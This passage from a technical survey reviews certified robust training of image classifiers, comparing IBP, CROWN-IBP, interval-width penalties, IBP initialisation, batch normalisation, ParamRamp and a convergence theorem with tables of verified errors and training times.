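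The method then works backwards from the margins, the leads of the correct class over its rivals. Each margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a neuron has a positive weight, a low output hurts the margin, so the method inserts the lower line. Where the weight is negative, it inserts the upper line. The result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs of that layer's ReLUs, and those inputs are linear in the outputs of the layer below. So the method substitutes, collects the weights and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. What remains has the form $a^\top x + c$, and its minimum over the box around an image $x_0$ is easy to find:

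$$\underline{m} = a^\top x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|$$

This improves on IBP because the absolute values come last. Positive and negative contributions from the same pixel can cancel while the weights are being collected. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and a toy network with one margin:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 1, \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 2.75$$

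Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[-1, 3]$. IBP allows the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 3, so its lower bound is −0.25 and it cannot certify the box. The backward pass replaces the first ReLU with $z_1$ and the second with $0.75(z_2 + 1)$. This gives the lower bound $0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 + 2.25$, which is never below 0.25 in the box. The margin is therefore positive everywhere in the box, and its true minimum is 0.75.

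### The weight beta

Training uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds:

$$\underline{m} = (1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. Beta ($\beta$) falls linearly from 1 to 0 during ramp-up, and after that the network trains on plain IBP. In the toy example, the averaged bound would be 0 halfway through ramp-up. Zhang and colleagues did not tune beta, and they departed from this schedule only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where beta stays at 1 throughout.

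Zhang and colleagues give up the tighter bound because training on linear relaxations alone seems to keep the weights small. In a small MNIST network trained with a perturbation radius that grew to 0.3, CAP bounds led to a final verified error of about 50%, compared with 11% for CROWN-IBP. Later work found further reasons why tighter bounds do not always train better networks. Switching to interval bounds also appears to cause little disruption. In one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, CROWN-IBP bounds were much tighter than interval bounds at the start of the ramp-up, but the average difference shrank to nearly zero as the network adapted to interval bounds.

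The first version uses beta inconsistently. In the main text, beta is the weight on the IBP bound and rises from 0 to 1, but in the appendix it falls from 1 to 0. A programmer who reimplemented the method with the main text's formula and the appendix's schedule would train on loose bounds first and tight bounds last, the reverse of the intended order. The second version fixes the formula.

### What the backward pass costs

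Full CROWN also uses backward passes to find the intervals of the inner neurons. This takes a lot of computation, since an inner layer can have thousands of neurons, while a ten-class network has only ten outputs. For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, an ordinary forward pass takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations, and full CROWN takes about $Ln$ times as many. CROWN-IBP gets the inner intervals from IBP, so with $k$ classes it takes about $k$ times as many operations as a forward pass. Its inner intervals, and therefore the lines around each ReLU, are looser than in full CROWN.

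Zhang and colleagues measured complete training runs on one consumer graphics card. For CAP, which has about the same theoretical cost as full CROWN, they used random projections to save time. The networks in this table are the cheapest and the most expensive of those they timed on a single card with all three methods:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cheapest | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s |
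| MNIST, most expensive | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s |
| CIFAR-10, cheapest for CAP | 734 s | 1,148 s | 2,372 s |
| CIFAR-10, most expensive | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s |

For the MNIST network that was slowest to train, the times were 17 minutes, one hour and almost two days. Overall, CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. The slowdown stays well below tenfold partly because the backward pass runs only during ramp-up. In the first version, CROWN-IBP took 7,005 seconds on the same MNIST network and IBP took the same time as in the later version, so a better implementation apparently cut CROWN-IBP's training time by almost half.

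### The gain at equal settings

CROWN-IBP's lead of 5.7 points over the re-run IBP baseline on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 partly reflects a different kappa. The CROWN-IBP network trained without any ordinary loss, whereas kappa ended at 0.5 for the baseline. The second version has results for both methods at each setting, all for the large 2018 architecture:

| Kappa | IBP: natural, verified error | CROWN-IBP: natural, verified error | Verified gain |
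|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 59.41%, 71.22% | 54.02%, 66.94% | 4.3 points |
| 1 to 0 | 58.43%, 70.81% | 55.27%, 67.76% | 3.1 points |
| 1 to 0.5 | 49.01%, 72.68% | 45.47%, 69.55% | 3.1 points |

The tighter early bounds seem to account for a gain of three to four points, not the 5.7 in the headline figures. This is still a clear improvement, because natural error also falls by three to five points. Zhang and colleagues also trained both methods with 33 combinations of starting and final kappa. At a verified error of 70%, CROWN-IBP lowered the natural error from roughly 55% to 45%.

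The gain is larger at 2/255, where the large network's verified error fell from 55.21% to 46.03% with kappa at 0. Beta never fell at this radius, so the backward pass was used throughout training and also to compute the certificates. In the first version of the paper, beta still fell to 0 at 2/255, so comparing the two versions roughly separates the effect of tighter bounds early in training from the effect of keeping them. Across eight mid-sized architectures trained without ordinary loss, the median verified error was 56.41% for IBP, 53.90% for CROWN-IBP with the change to intervals, and 50.83% without it. Each effect therefore accounts for about half of the gain. The stronger verifier does not explain all of the improvement, because the large network's error under a PGD attack also fell, from 49.72% to 40.28%.

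On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP for a radius of 0.4 with a longer schedule than IBP, and report that IBP got worse by one to two points with that schedule. With IBP's schedule, CROWN-IBP had verified errors of 7.01% at radius 0.3 and 12.84% at 0.4, compared with 8.47% and 14.80% for the best IBP networks. The difference in schedule therefore explains only a small part of CROWN-IBP's advantage.

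### Best, median and worst

These comparisons use an architecture and schedules that DeepMind had already tuned for IBP. To find out what happens without such tuning, Zhang and colleagues designed 18 architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, ranging from two narrow convolutional layers to four wide ones. They trained each with both methods, using three settings for kappa and four ramp-up lengths: 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs on MNIST, and 30, 60, 90 and 120 on CIFAR-10. A full grid for a single CIFAR-10 radius takes 408 training runs, so the networks had to be small enough for one graphics card. The training radius always equalled the test radius. For each setting they reported the best, median and worst verified error, separately for small and medium networks.

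| Setting | IBP: best, median, worst | CROWN-IBP: best, median, worst |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3, medium, kappa 0 | 10.43%, 10.83%, 11.99% | 7.46%, 8.47%, 8.57% |
| MNIST 0.4, small, kappa 0 | 16.72%, 18.89%, 37.42% | 15.38%, 18.57%, 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, medium, kappa 0 | 72.75%, 73.23%, 73.82% | 70.79%, 71.61%, 72.29% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, small, kappa 1 to 0.5 | 73.88%, 75.16%, 76.93% | 72.59%, 74.71%, 76.11% |
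| CIFAR-10 8/255, medium, kappa 1 to 0.5 | 74.84%, 75.59%, 97.93% | 73.48%, 74.69%, 76.66% |

The most striking failure is in the last row, where the worst IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, higher than the 90% of a network that always predicts the same class. Its natural error was 54.12%, close to the median network's 54.41%, so someone who watched only the natural error would not have noticed the failure. The network had learned to classify photographs, but its weights did not produce useful interval bounds.

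It is a little surprising that this happened with kappa ending at 0.5, because Gowal and colleagues had added the ordinary loss partly to stabilise training. Without it, the worst medium network reached 73.82%. One possible explanation is that the ordinary loss lets the optimiser make easier progress by improving natural accuracy while the certified loss stays high. But with short ramp-ups, IBP with kappa at 0 failed to converge on some architectures, so no setting of kappa was safe everywhere.

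In the MNIST row at radius 0.4, the two medians differ by 0.32 points and the two worst cases by almost 13, so the median alone would be misleading. Instability does not explain all of the gap between median and worst case. In five repeated CROWN-IBP runs, the two architectures with the highest errors averaged 24.6% each and varied little. They have only four filters in the first convolutional layer and eight in the next, so they are probably too small for this radius. Their size seems to explain CROWN-IBP's worst case of 24.56%. IBP's worst case of 37.42% is far higher, and instability is the more likely cause.

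The evidence for CROWN-IBP is strong for medium networks with kappa at 0, where its worst architecture beat IBP's best in both rows of the table. For the small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the ranges overlap almost completely and the medians differ by less than half a point. The gain evidently depends on network size, perhaps because interval bounds become looser as networks get wider and deeper.

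The experiment on ramp-up length is harder to interpret because the length also determines when the learning rate starts to fall. The rate halves every ten epochs after the ramp-up ends, and the total number of epochs is fixed. On MNIST, a ten-epoch ramp-up leaves time for about eight halvings, and a 60-epoch ramp-up leaves time for three or four. A poor result after a short ramp-up can therefore come from the fast growth of the radius, the early drop in the learning rate, or both. At radius 0.1, a shorter ramp-up improved the larger networks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to early stopping, which limits overfitting.

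### Architectures, seeds and hardware

Testing many architectures protects well against hand-picking. It also shows what a user can expect from a new network with standard settings, but not whether the same network would fail again with another random seed. The result for the worst of the eight networks comes from a single training run, so the 97.93% could be due to bad luck or to the architecture. Both versions of the paper report the same three IBP figures to the second decimal, so the revision evidently reused the old runs and adds no independent evidence on this point.

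The paper's only repeated runs cover CROWN-IBP on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the ten small architectures five times at each of four radii. The standard deviation of the verified error was at most 0.3 points in nearly all cases and never more than 0.9. They conclude that "reproducibility is not an issue for CROWN-IBP", which is fair for small networks on MNIST. They also write that IBP varies considerably across initialisations, but without repeated IBP runs, the paper cannot show how much steadier CROWN-IBP is across seeds.

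For CIFAR-10, the nearest thing to a repeated run is a change of hardware. Zhang and colleagues had trained their best networks on 32 TPU cores to match the 2018 setup, and then implemented CROWN-IBP again for four consumer graphics cards. The results were close:

| Radius | TPU: natural, verified error | GPU: natural, verified error |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 28.48%, 46.03% | 29.18%, 45.50% |
| 8/255 | 54.02%, 66.94% | 54.60%, 67.11% |

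A run on the four cards took about 25 hours, compared with 11 for IBP. University groups could therefore obtain the result themselves, which may have mattered as much for later research as the lower error. Two pairs of runs are too few to estimate random variation reliably, but they make it unlikely that the gain of three to four points at 8/255 is an artifact of one machine or one program.

### Penalising wide intervals

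Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tried a simpler remedy. They kept the interval bounds and added the squared widths of the intervals in all $K$ layers to the loss:

$$L = \kappa \, L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{certified}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \overline{z}_k - \underline{z}_k \rVert^2$$

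Here $\overline{z}_k$ and $\underline{z}_k$ are the upper and lower bounds in layer $k$. IBP already computes these bounds, so the penalty adds almost no computation. The penalty is meant to encourage narrow intervals in each layer directly, whereas plain IBP does so only through the final margins.

Morawiecki and colleagues' learning curves show IBP sometimes getting stuck. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, a large IBP network quickly reached a natural error of about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. With the penalty, verified error fell steadily. On MNIST at radius 0.4, they increased the radius 2.5 times as fast as the 2018 recipe. The penalised network still converged, but plain IBP did not, and its hidden intervals never stabilised. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 points lower with the penalty. These experiments support the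 same diagnosis as CROWN-IBP, that training fails when the intervals stay wide early on. However, the paper reports no repeated runs and does not compare the penalty with CROWN-IBP.

The final errors are much less convincing. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper reports a verified error of 60.12% for a small penalised network. Zhang and colleagues' best verified error with the same small architecture and radius was 70.76%. Their large record network had an error of 65.42% even under a PGD attack, which can only underestimate the worst case. Morawiecki and colleagues also list a suspiciously good baseline of 65.89% for a large plain IBP network, which is lower than DeepMind's disputed record.

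Both methods look too good, so the cause is probably the measurement and not the penalty. The radius may have been set on the wrong scale, as in the errors of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev. Morawiecki and colleagues normalised the images, and a radius of 8/255 on the normalised scale would be only about 1.6/255 on the pixel scale. This is a guess, because the paper does not specify the scale.

If the scale is the same for both methods, the paper's own comparisons are still informative, but the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the medium IBP network ended with a verified error of 100%, and the penalty lowered it to 61.81%. But for the large SVHN network, the penalty raised the verified error from 52.37% to 59.16% and the natural error from 20.00% to 42.62%. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had kept a schedule tuned for plain IBP. The penalty may also be too strong there,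 because the printed formula gives it no adjustable weight and the sum grows with the number of neurons. Their shorter conference paper of the same title (Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the table of final errors but keeps the learning curves.

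## 2021 and 2022: initial weights, batch normalisation and shorter training

By 2020 the best CIFAR-10 results with interval bounds took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs, and much of that time went into raising the radius slowly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the need for long schedules to two causes. The intervals explode from layer to layer with standard initial weights, and IBP training switches off most ReLU neurons, especially if the ramp-up is short. They used smaller initial weights, batch normalisation in every layer and two penalties during ramp-up, which together cut CIFAR-10 training to 160 epochs. ("Warmup" in their title covers both the ordinary training at radius zero and the ramp-up.) According to Mao, Balauca and Vechev, every later IBP-based method in CTBENCH uses these changes.

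### How fast the intervals grow

Take a layer whose neurons have $n$ inputs each, with independent random weights $W$ that are symmetric around zero. Let $D_k$ be the width of a neuron's interval in layer $k$ before the ReLU, and $d_k$ the width after it. The width is twice the radius, so both grow at the same rate, and the IBP rule for linear layers gives:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_k] = n\,\mathbb{E}|W|\;\mathbb{E}[d_{k-1}]$$

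The ReLU then halves the expected width. To see why, flip the signs of all the weights of one neuron. The centre of its interval moves from $c$ to $-c$ and the width stays the same, and with symmetric weights both versions are equally likely. If one interval lies entirely above zero, the ReLU keeps its full width $D$ and reduces its mirror image to a single point. If the interval contains zero, the ReLU keeps $D/2 + c$ of one version and $D/2 - c$ of the other. In both cases the pair keeps $D$ out of $2D$. The expected growth per layer is therefore

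$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[D_k]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{k-1}]} = \frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W| = \frac{n\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

where the last step holds for Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, because their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The growth factor is exactly 1 if $\sigma = \sqrt{2\pi}/n$. Shi and colleagues call this choice IBP initialisation.

A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has $n = 576$ inputs. Kaiming initialisation, a common standard for ReLU networks, gives the weights a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.059 here. Each layer then widens the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, or about 13.5, so two such layers make them 183 times wider. IBP initialisation uses a standard deviation of 0.0044.

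The figure of 13.5 does not apply to the earlier certified networks, which used other initial weights. Shi and colleagues measured the growth factor over 100 random draws for each scheme:

| Initial weights | Formula | 576 inputs | 1,152 inputs | 32,768 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier uniform (CROWN-IBP) | √n / 4 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal (2018 recipe) | none given | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
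| Kaiming Gaussian | √(n/π) | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| IBP initialisation | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formulas match the measurements. For CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most later comparisons, multiplying the Xavier factors of the six hidden layers gives a growth factor of about 150,000. The derivation needs a small correction for the first layer. Pixels reach it without passing through a ReLU, which would halve their interval widths, so IBP initialisation doubles the widths there. This happens only once and does no harm.

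Kaiming weights did worse than Xavier weights, as expected if wide initial intervals slow training down. With plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error was 68.07% with Kaiming weights and 67.01% with Xavier weights.

### What smaller weights cannot change

Smaller weights also shrink the activations. With Kaiming weights and 576 inputs, the activations of an unperturbed image keep their typical size from layer to layer, while the intervals grow 13.5-fold in each layer. IBP initialisation keeps the intervals the same size but multiplies the variance of the activations by $\pi/n$ in each layer, so their standard deviation falls by a factor of 13.5. The intervals therefore widen equally fast relative to the activations under both schemes.

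Mao and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with random Gaussian weights, tightness (the true radius divided by the IBP radius) does not depend on the variance of the weights. With 500 neurons between two layers, tightness is about 0.056, so IBP overestimates the radius roughly 18-fold, and the overestimate grows exponentially with depth. IBP initialisation can therefore reduce the first certified losses to a manageable size, but training has to tighten the bounds.

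### Batch normalisation in every layer

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's values over the current batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In certified training, Shi and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and apply the same linear map to both ends of each interval. Earlier certified networks had it in some layers only. The CNN7 that Xu and colleagues trained with a faster CROWN-IBP in 2020, for example, lacked it after the hidden fully connected layer. (Even with the right layers, the code can go wrong, as CTBENCH later found in several programs.)

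Shi and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation weakens the effect of the new initialisation, but show that some of the effect survives. In principle none should, because dividing by the standard deviation of a layer's output undoes any rescaling of its weights. In the first epoch, however, the logarithm of the total interval growth was 11.56 with IBP initialisation and 16.29 without. A few epochs later the gap had shrunk to 0.66. The early difference may arise because small weights change faster in relative terms, since the optimiser, Adam, takes steps of similar size whatever the scale of the weights.

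The paper's main argument for batch normalisation concerns the ReLU neurons. A neuron is active for an image if its whole interval is above zero, and inactive if its whole interval is below. An inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, with an interval of width zero, so switching neurons off is an easy way for training to narrow the bounds. Centring the values around zero works against this. Shi and colleagues tested the two steps of batch normalisation separately, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

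| Batch normalisation | Active | Inactive | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.91% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.07% |
| Scaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.58% |

The last row is the result of the full method, so the other rows presumably also include the new initialisation and the penalties. If so, these two changes do not improve the result without batch normalisation, since the first row's 69.91% is no better than the 69.43% that plain IBP reached with none of the changes. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that, without batch normalisation, a network can satisfy the penalty on wide intervals simply by making all its outputs small.

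### Two penalties during ramp-up

The first penalty keeps the intervals from widening again once training has started. Let $\bar D_k$ be the mean interval width in layer $k$ over the current batch, $\bar D_0$ the width at the input and $K$ the number of hidden layers:

$$L_{\text{width}} = \frac{1}{\tau K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\Big(0,\; \tau - \frac{\bar D_0}{\bar D_k}\Big)$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is 0.5, so a layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as those at the input.

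The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, $\alpha_k$ is the sum of the interval centres of the active neurons divided by the corresponding sum for the inactive ones, with the sign reversed. A second ratio, $\beta_k$, compares what the two groups contribute to the variance of the centres. The penalty applies when either ratio leaves the range from 0.5 to 2:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \frac{1}{\tau K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\max\big(0, \tau - \min(\alpha_k, \tfrac{1}{\alpha_k})\big) + \max\big(0, \tau - \min(\beta_k, \tfrac{1}{\beta_k})\big)\Big]$$

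Suppose a layer has 10 active neurons centred at 1 and 90 inactive ones centred at −0.5. Then $\alpha_k$ is 10/45, or 0.22, and the penalty applies. A few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones, so the penalty does not require equal numbers of each. This may be why three quarters of the neurons are still inactive in the final network.

The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{certified}} + \lambda_0\Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\text{final}}}\Big)\big(L_{\text{width}} + L_{\text{balance}}\big)$$

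with no ordinary loss, so kappa is zero throughout. The penalties fade out as the radius grows and are gone when it reaches its final value. They also have a fixed maximum, unlike the squared widths that Morawiecki and colleagues added up over all neurons. Shi and colleagues used $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, values from 0.1 to 2 gave mean verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, so the method does not depend on a lucky choice.

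### What each part contributes

The main ablation trained CNN7 five times for each combination, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The short schedule has a ramp-up of 20 epochs and the long one has 80. The table gives mean verified errors:

| Changes | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation, convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation, every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
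| … and IBP initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| … and IBP initialisation, width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| … and IBP initialisation, balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| … and both penalties, old initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Over 160 epochs the changes lower the error by 3.9 points, of which batch normalisation accounts for 2.4. Nearly all of that 2.4 comes from applying it to the one fully connected layer that earlier networks had left unnormalised. IBP initialisation without the penalties raises the error by 0.6 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal hurts early training, when the radius is still small and certified training resembles ordinary training. Combined with the penalties, the initialisation lowers the error by 0.8 points. Its derivation is the neatest part of the paper, but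 the initialisation contributes the least to the gain, at least in CNN7. In a ResNeXt on TinyImageNet, a deeper network where the intervals explode more, the initialisation noticeably sped up the early epochs.

The repeated runs also include plain IBP, which the 2019 work did not repeat. Plain IBP without batch normalisation had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points over five seeds in 160 epochs, and 0.18 in 70 epochs, so none of these runs can have collapsed. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues describe training that diverges or gets stuck, but this instability does not appear as variation between seeds in this network. It seems to depend more on the architecture, the radius and the schedule.

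### 65.03% in 160 epochs

The main result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a verified error of 65.03%, the best of five runs with a mean of 65.58%. The paper reports both figures and explains that earlier work had reported single runs. But the better figure became the reference, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev list the equivalent certified accuracy, 34.97%, as the published result for IBP.

The next table compares this result with earlier ones and with *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the activation function ParamRamp at about the same time. Shi and colleagues estimated the training times, which are converted here to hours on one consumer graphics card. The two rows for 160 epochs give mean errors.

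| Method | Epochs | Natural error | Verified error | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 record (with PGD loss) | 3,200 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 3,200 | 54.02% | 66.94% | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP, faster version of 2020 | 2,000 | 53.71% | 66.62% | 58 |
| CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 51.94% | 65.08% | 153 |
| IBP, batch normalisation in every layer | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% | 2.4 |
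| IBP, all changes | 160 | 51.72% | 65.58% | 2.6 |

The paper reports a 20- to 60-fold reduction in training time. The lower figure is relative to the faster CROWN-IBP (22-fold) and the upper to CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp (58-fold). Relative to the 2018 IBP recipe, the reduction is 17-fold. Almost all of it comes from training for fewer epochs, since the penalties make training about 9% slower than plain IBP.

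In the second-to-last row, plain IBP with batch normalisation and no PGD loss beat the disputed 2018 record's verified error by 1.4 points in a twentieth of the epochs. The network was different and the natural error was 3.3 points higher, so this does not reproduce the record, but it shows that a verified error below 68% does not require 32 TPU cores. Shi and colleagues also tried the larger training radius of 1.1 times the test radius and found that it made little difference on CIFAR-10.

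On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the method reached a verified error of 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% in 800 epochs for the best earlier result. Its natural error was higher, at 74.29% against 72.18%. Plain IBP with batch normalisation reached a verified error of 82.84% on the same schedule, about half a point higher than with the initialisation and penalties added. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of that difference is due to chance.

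The method's gain over plain IBP with batch normalisation was similar for other architectures and perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 1.5 percentage points for a Wide-ResNet and 1.4 for a ResNeXt. With CNN7, it was 1.6 points at 2/255 and 0.8 at 16/255. At 2/255, though, the method's verified error of 47.15% was well above the 43.61% of a CROWN-IBP variant that keeps its tighter bounds until the end of training.

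### Dead neurons

The second cause is inactive neurons, which Lyu and colleagues call dead. They found that most neurons in the large 2018 architecture were dead after IBP training on CIFAR-10, whereas more than 95% were unstable in an ordinarily trained network. They note that gradients cannot pass through a dead neuron, so parts of the network may stop learning, and that a layer that outputs mostly zeros can represent less.

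Dead neurons also explain why tighter verifiers gain so little on these networks. For a dead neuron, a linear relaxation gives the same bounds as the interval, so it cannot improve on them. Lyu and colleagues used a relaxation guaranteed to be at least as tight as IBP, but on one IBP-trained network it lowered the verified error only from 70.10% to 69.98%.

ParamRamp is an activation function that rises like a ReLU but becomes flat again above a bending point, which training sets separately for each neuron. This gives neurons a second way to be insensitive to perturbations, because they can also be "right dead", with a constant output above zero. Compared with ReLU under IBP training, the best variant lowered the IBP-verified error from 70.81% to 67.26% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 14.80% to 10.90% on MNIST at 0.4. The ReLU figures come from earlier papers, not new runs.

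Leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat left side of ReLU with a slight slope so that gradients can pass, achieved 2.5 points of this 3.5-point gain. It reached an error of 68.32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the slope shrank to zero during training, which suggests that blocked gradients are part of the problem in IBP training. With CROWN-IBP, however, the same leaky ReLU raised the error from 66.94% to 72.28%, while ParamRamp lowered it to 65.19%. Shi and colleagues observed that about 19% of neurons in CROWN-IBP networks are active even without their penalties, because linear relaxations are exact for active neurons too. The leaky slope therefore had fewer blocked gradients to fix, but this does not explain why it raised the error so much.

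Up to this point the evidence fits a simple rule: the more neurons stay active, the better the network. In 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found an exception. They measured model utilisation, the share of neurons that an unperturbed image activates, for networks trained on MNIST with several methods. At radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS (a 2023 method that uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest) deactivated more neurons than IBP did. Yet both were more accurate:

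| MNIST, radius 0.1 | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |

At radius 0.3 the order reversed, and the two newer methods kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the large radius. Mao, Balauca and Vechev conclude that a good method keeps as many neurons active as the task requires, and that this number varies.

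Their result weakens the claim that inactive neurons are harmful in themselves. All these measurements count neurons that are off for a given image, but such neurons can still be useful. For example, a neuron that responds only to sevens is off for about 90% of the digits. Even the ordinarily trained MNIST network used only 43% of its neurons on an average image. A neuron that is off for every image is a loss, but the published percentages do not separate these neurons from those that are off for only some images. In the batch normalisation experiment, errors were lower when fewer neurons were inactive, but batch normalisation also makes ordinary training easier, so the balance of neurons may not be the cause.

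### A convergence theorem and its limits

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first proof that IBP training can succeed. They study a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and two classes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r^\top x)$$

The weights $w_r$ start as standard Gaussian vectors. The output weights $a_r$ are randomly +1 or −1 and never change. Training minimises the certified loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the radius is fixed from the start. The data must also be such that no vector in the box around one image is parallel to a vector in the box around another.

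Let there be $N$ training images with $d$ pixels each. The theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights. It says that training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training image, provided that the radius is small enough and the network wide enough:

$$\epsilon < \frac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{C\,d^{2.5}N^4}, \qquad \sqrt m > \frac{C'\,d^{1.5}N^4}{\delta^2\lambda_0^2 - C\,\epsilon\,d^{2.5}N^4}$$

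$C$ and $C'$ do not depend on the width. $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the margin bound of another. An intermediate step gives a second, similar limit on the radius.

These formulas follow from the last inequality of the proof. The printed theorem differs from them in three slips that do not affect the argument. It has a plus sign in the denominator of the width condition, which would mean that a larger radius needs a narrower network. It also has $N^3$ instead of $N^4$ in the radius condition and an extra factor $\delta\lambda_0$ in the numerator of the width condition.

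The proof compares how long the weights stay close to their initial values with how long training needs to certify all images. While the weights stay close, the certified loss falls exponentially. Each neuron's weights move more slowly in a wider network, so this phase lasts for a time proportional to $\sqrt m$. The time needed to certify all images grows with the initial certified loss, which contains a term proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt m$ because the interval widths of all the neurons add up. Widening the network therefore lengthens both times, and above a certain radius no width is enough. This limit comes from the same explosion of bounds at initialisation, and proofs for ordinary training don't have it.

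The theorem's conditions are extremely far from practice. For two MNIST classes, with 784 pixels and about 11,000 images, even if $\lambda_0$ has its largest conceivable value, about 784, and the constants are of ordinary size, the permitted radius is around $10^{-18}$. The usual MNIST radii are 0.1 to 0.4. The required width is around $10^{29}$ neurons, even at radius zero. Huge widths are common in proofs of this type, but the limit on the radius is specific to IBP. The theorem also gives guarantees only for training images, not test images.

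Wang and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction by training such networks to tell twos from fives for 70 epochs at a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Practical IBP training reaches a radius of 0.4 on all ten digits, but it raises the radius gradually, and the theorem does not cover a changing radius.

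## 2021 to 2025: why looser bounds often train better networks

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP starts training with tight bounds and finishes with interval bounds. Networks trained only on tight relaxations often reach lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP, even though a tighter relaxation estimates the worst-case loss more closely and so should penalise the network less for errors it cannot make. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. In most explanations, the cause is the shape of the loss, which is harder to minimise for tight relaxations. The evidence partly supports this, but it also shows that the paradox occurs mainly at large perturbation radii.

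### Five relaxations on one network

*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, systematically compares five relaxations by training the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each. Three are IBP, CROWN and DeepZ, which gives the same bounds as CAP. The fourth is CROWN-IBP with beta fixed at 1, so that training never switches to intervals. The fifth, hBox, treats unstable neurons as IBP does but keeps exact linear formulas for everything else.

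To score tightness, they took an ordinarily trained network and plotted the share of images that each relaxation certifies against the radius. The score is the area under this curve. For the accuracies, they certified each network with the relaxation that had trained it:

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, radius 0.1 | Certified, radius 0.3 | Adversarial, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
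| IBP | 0.73 | 94.6% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 92.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CROWN-IBP, beta 1 | 2.15 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 94.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 94.5% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

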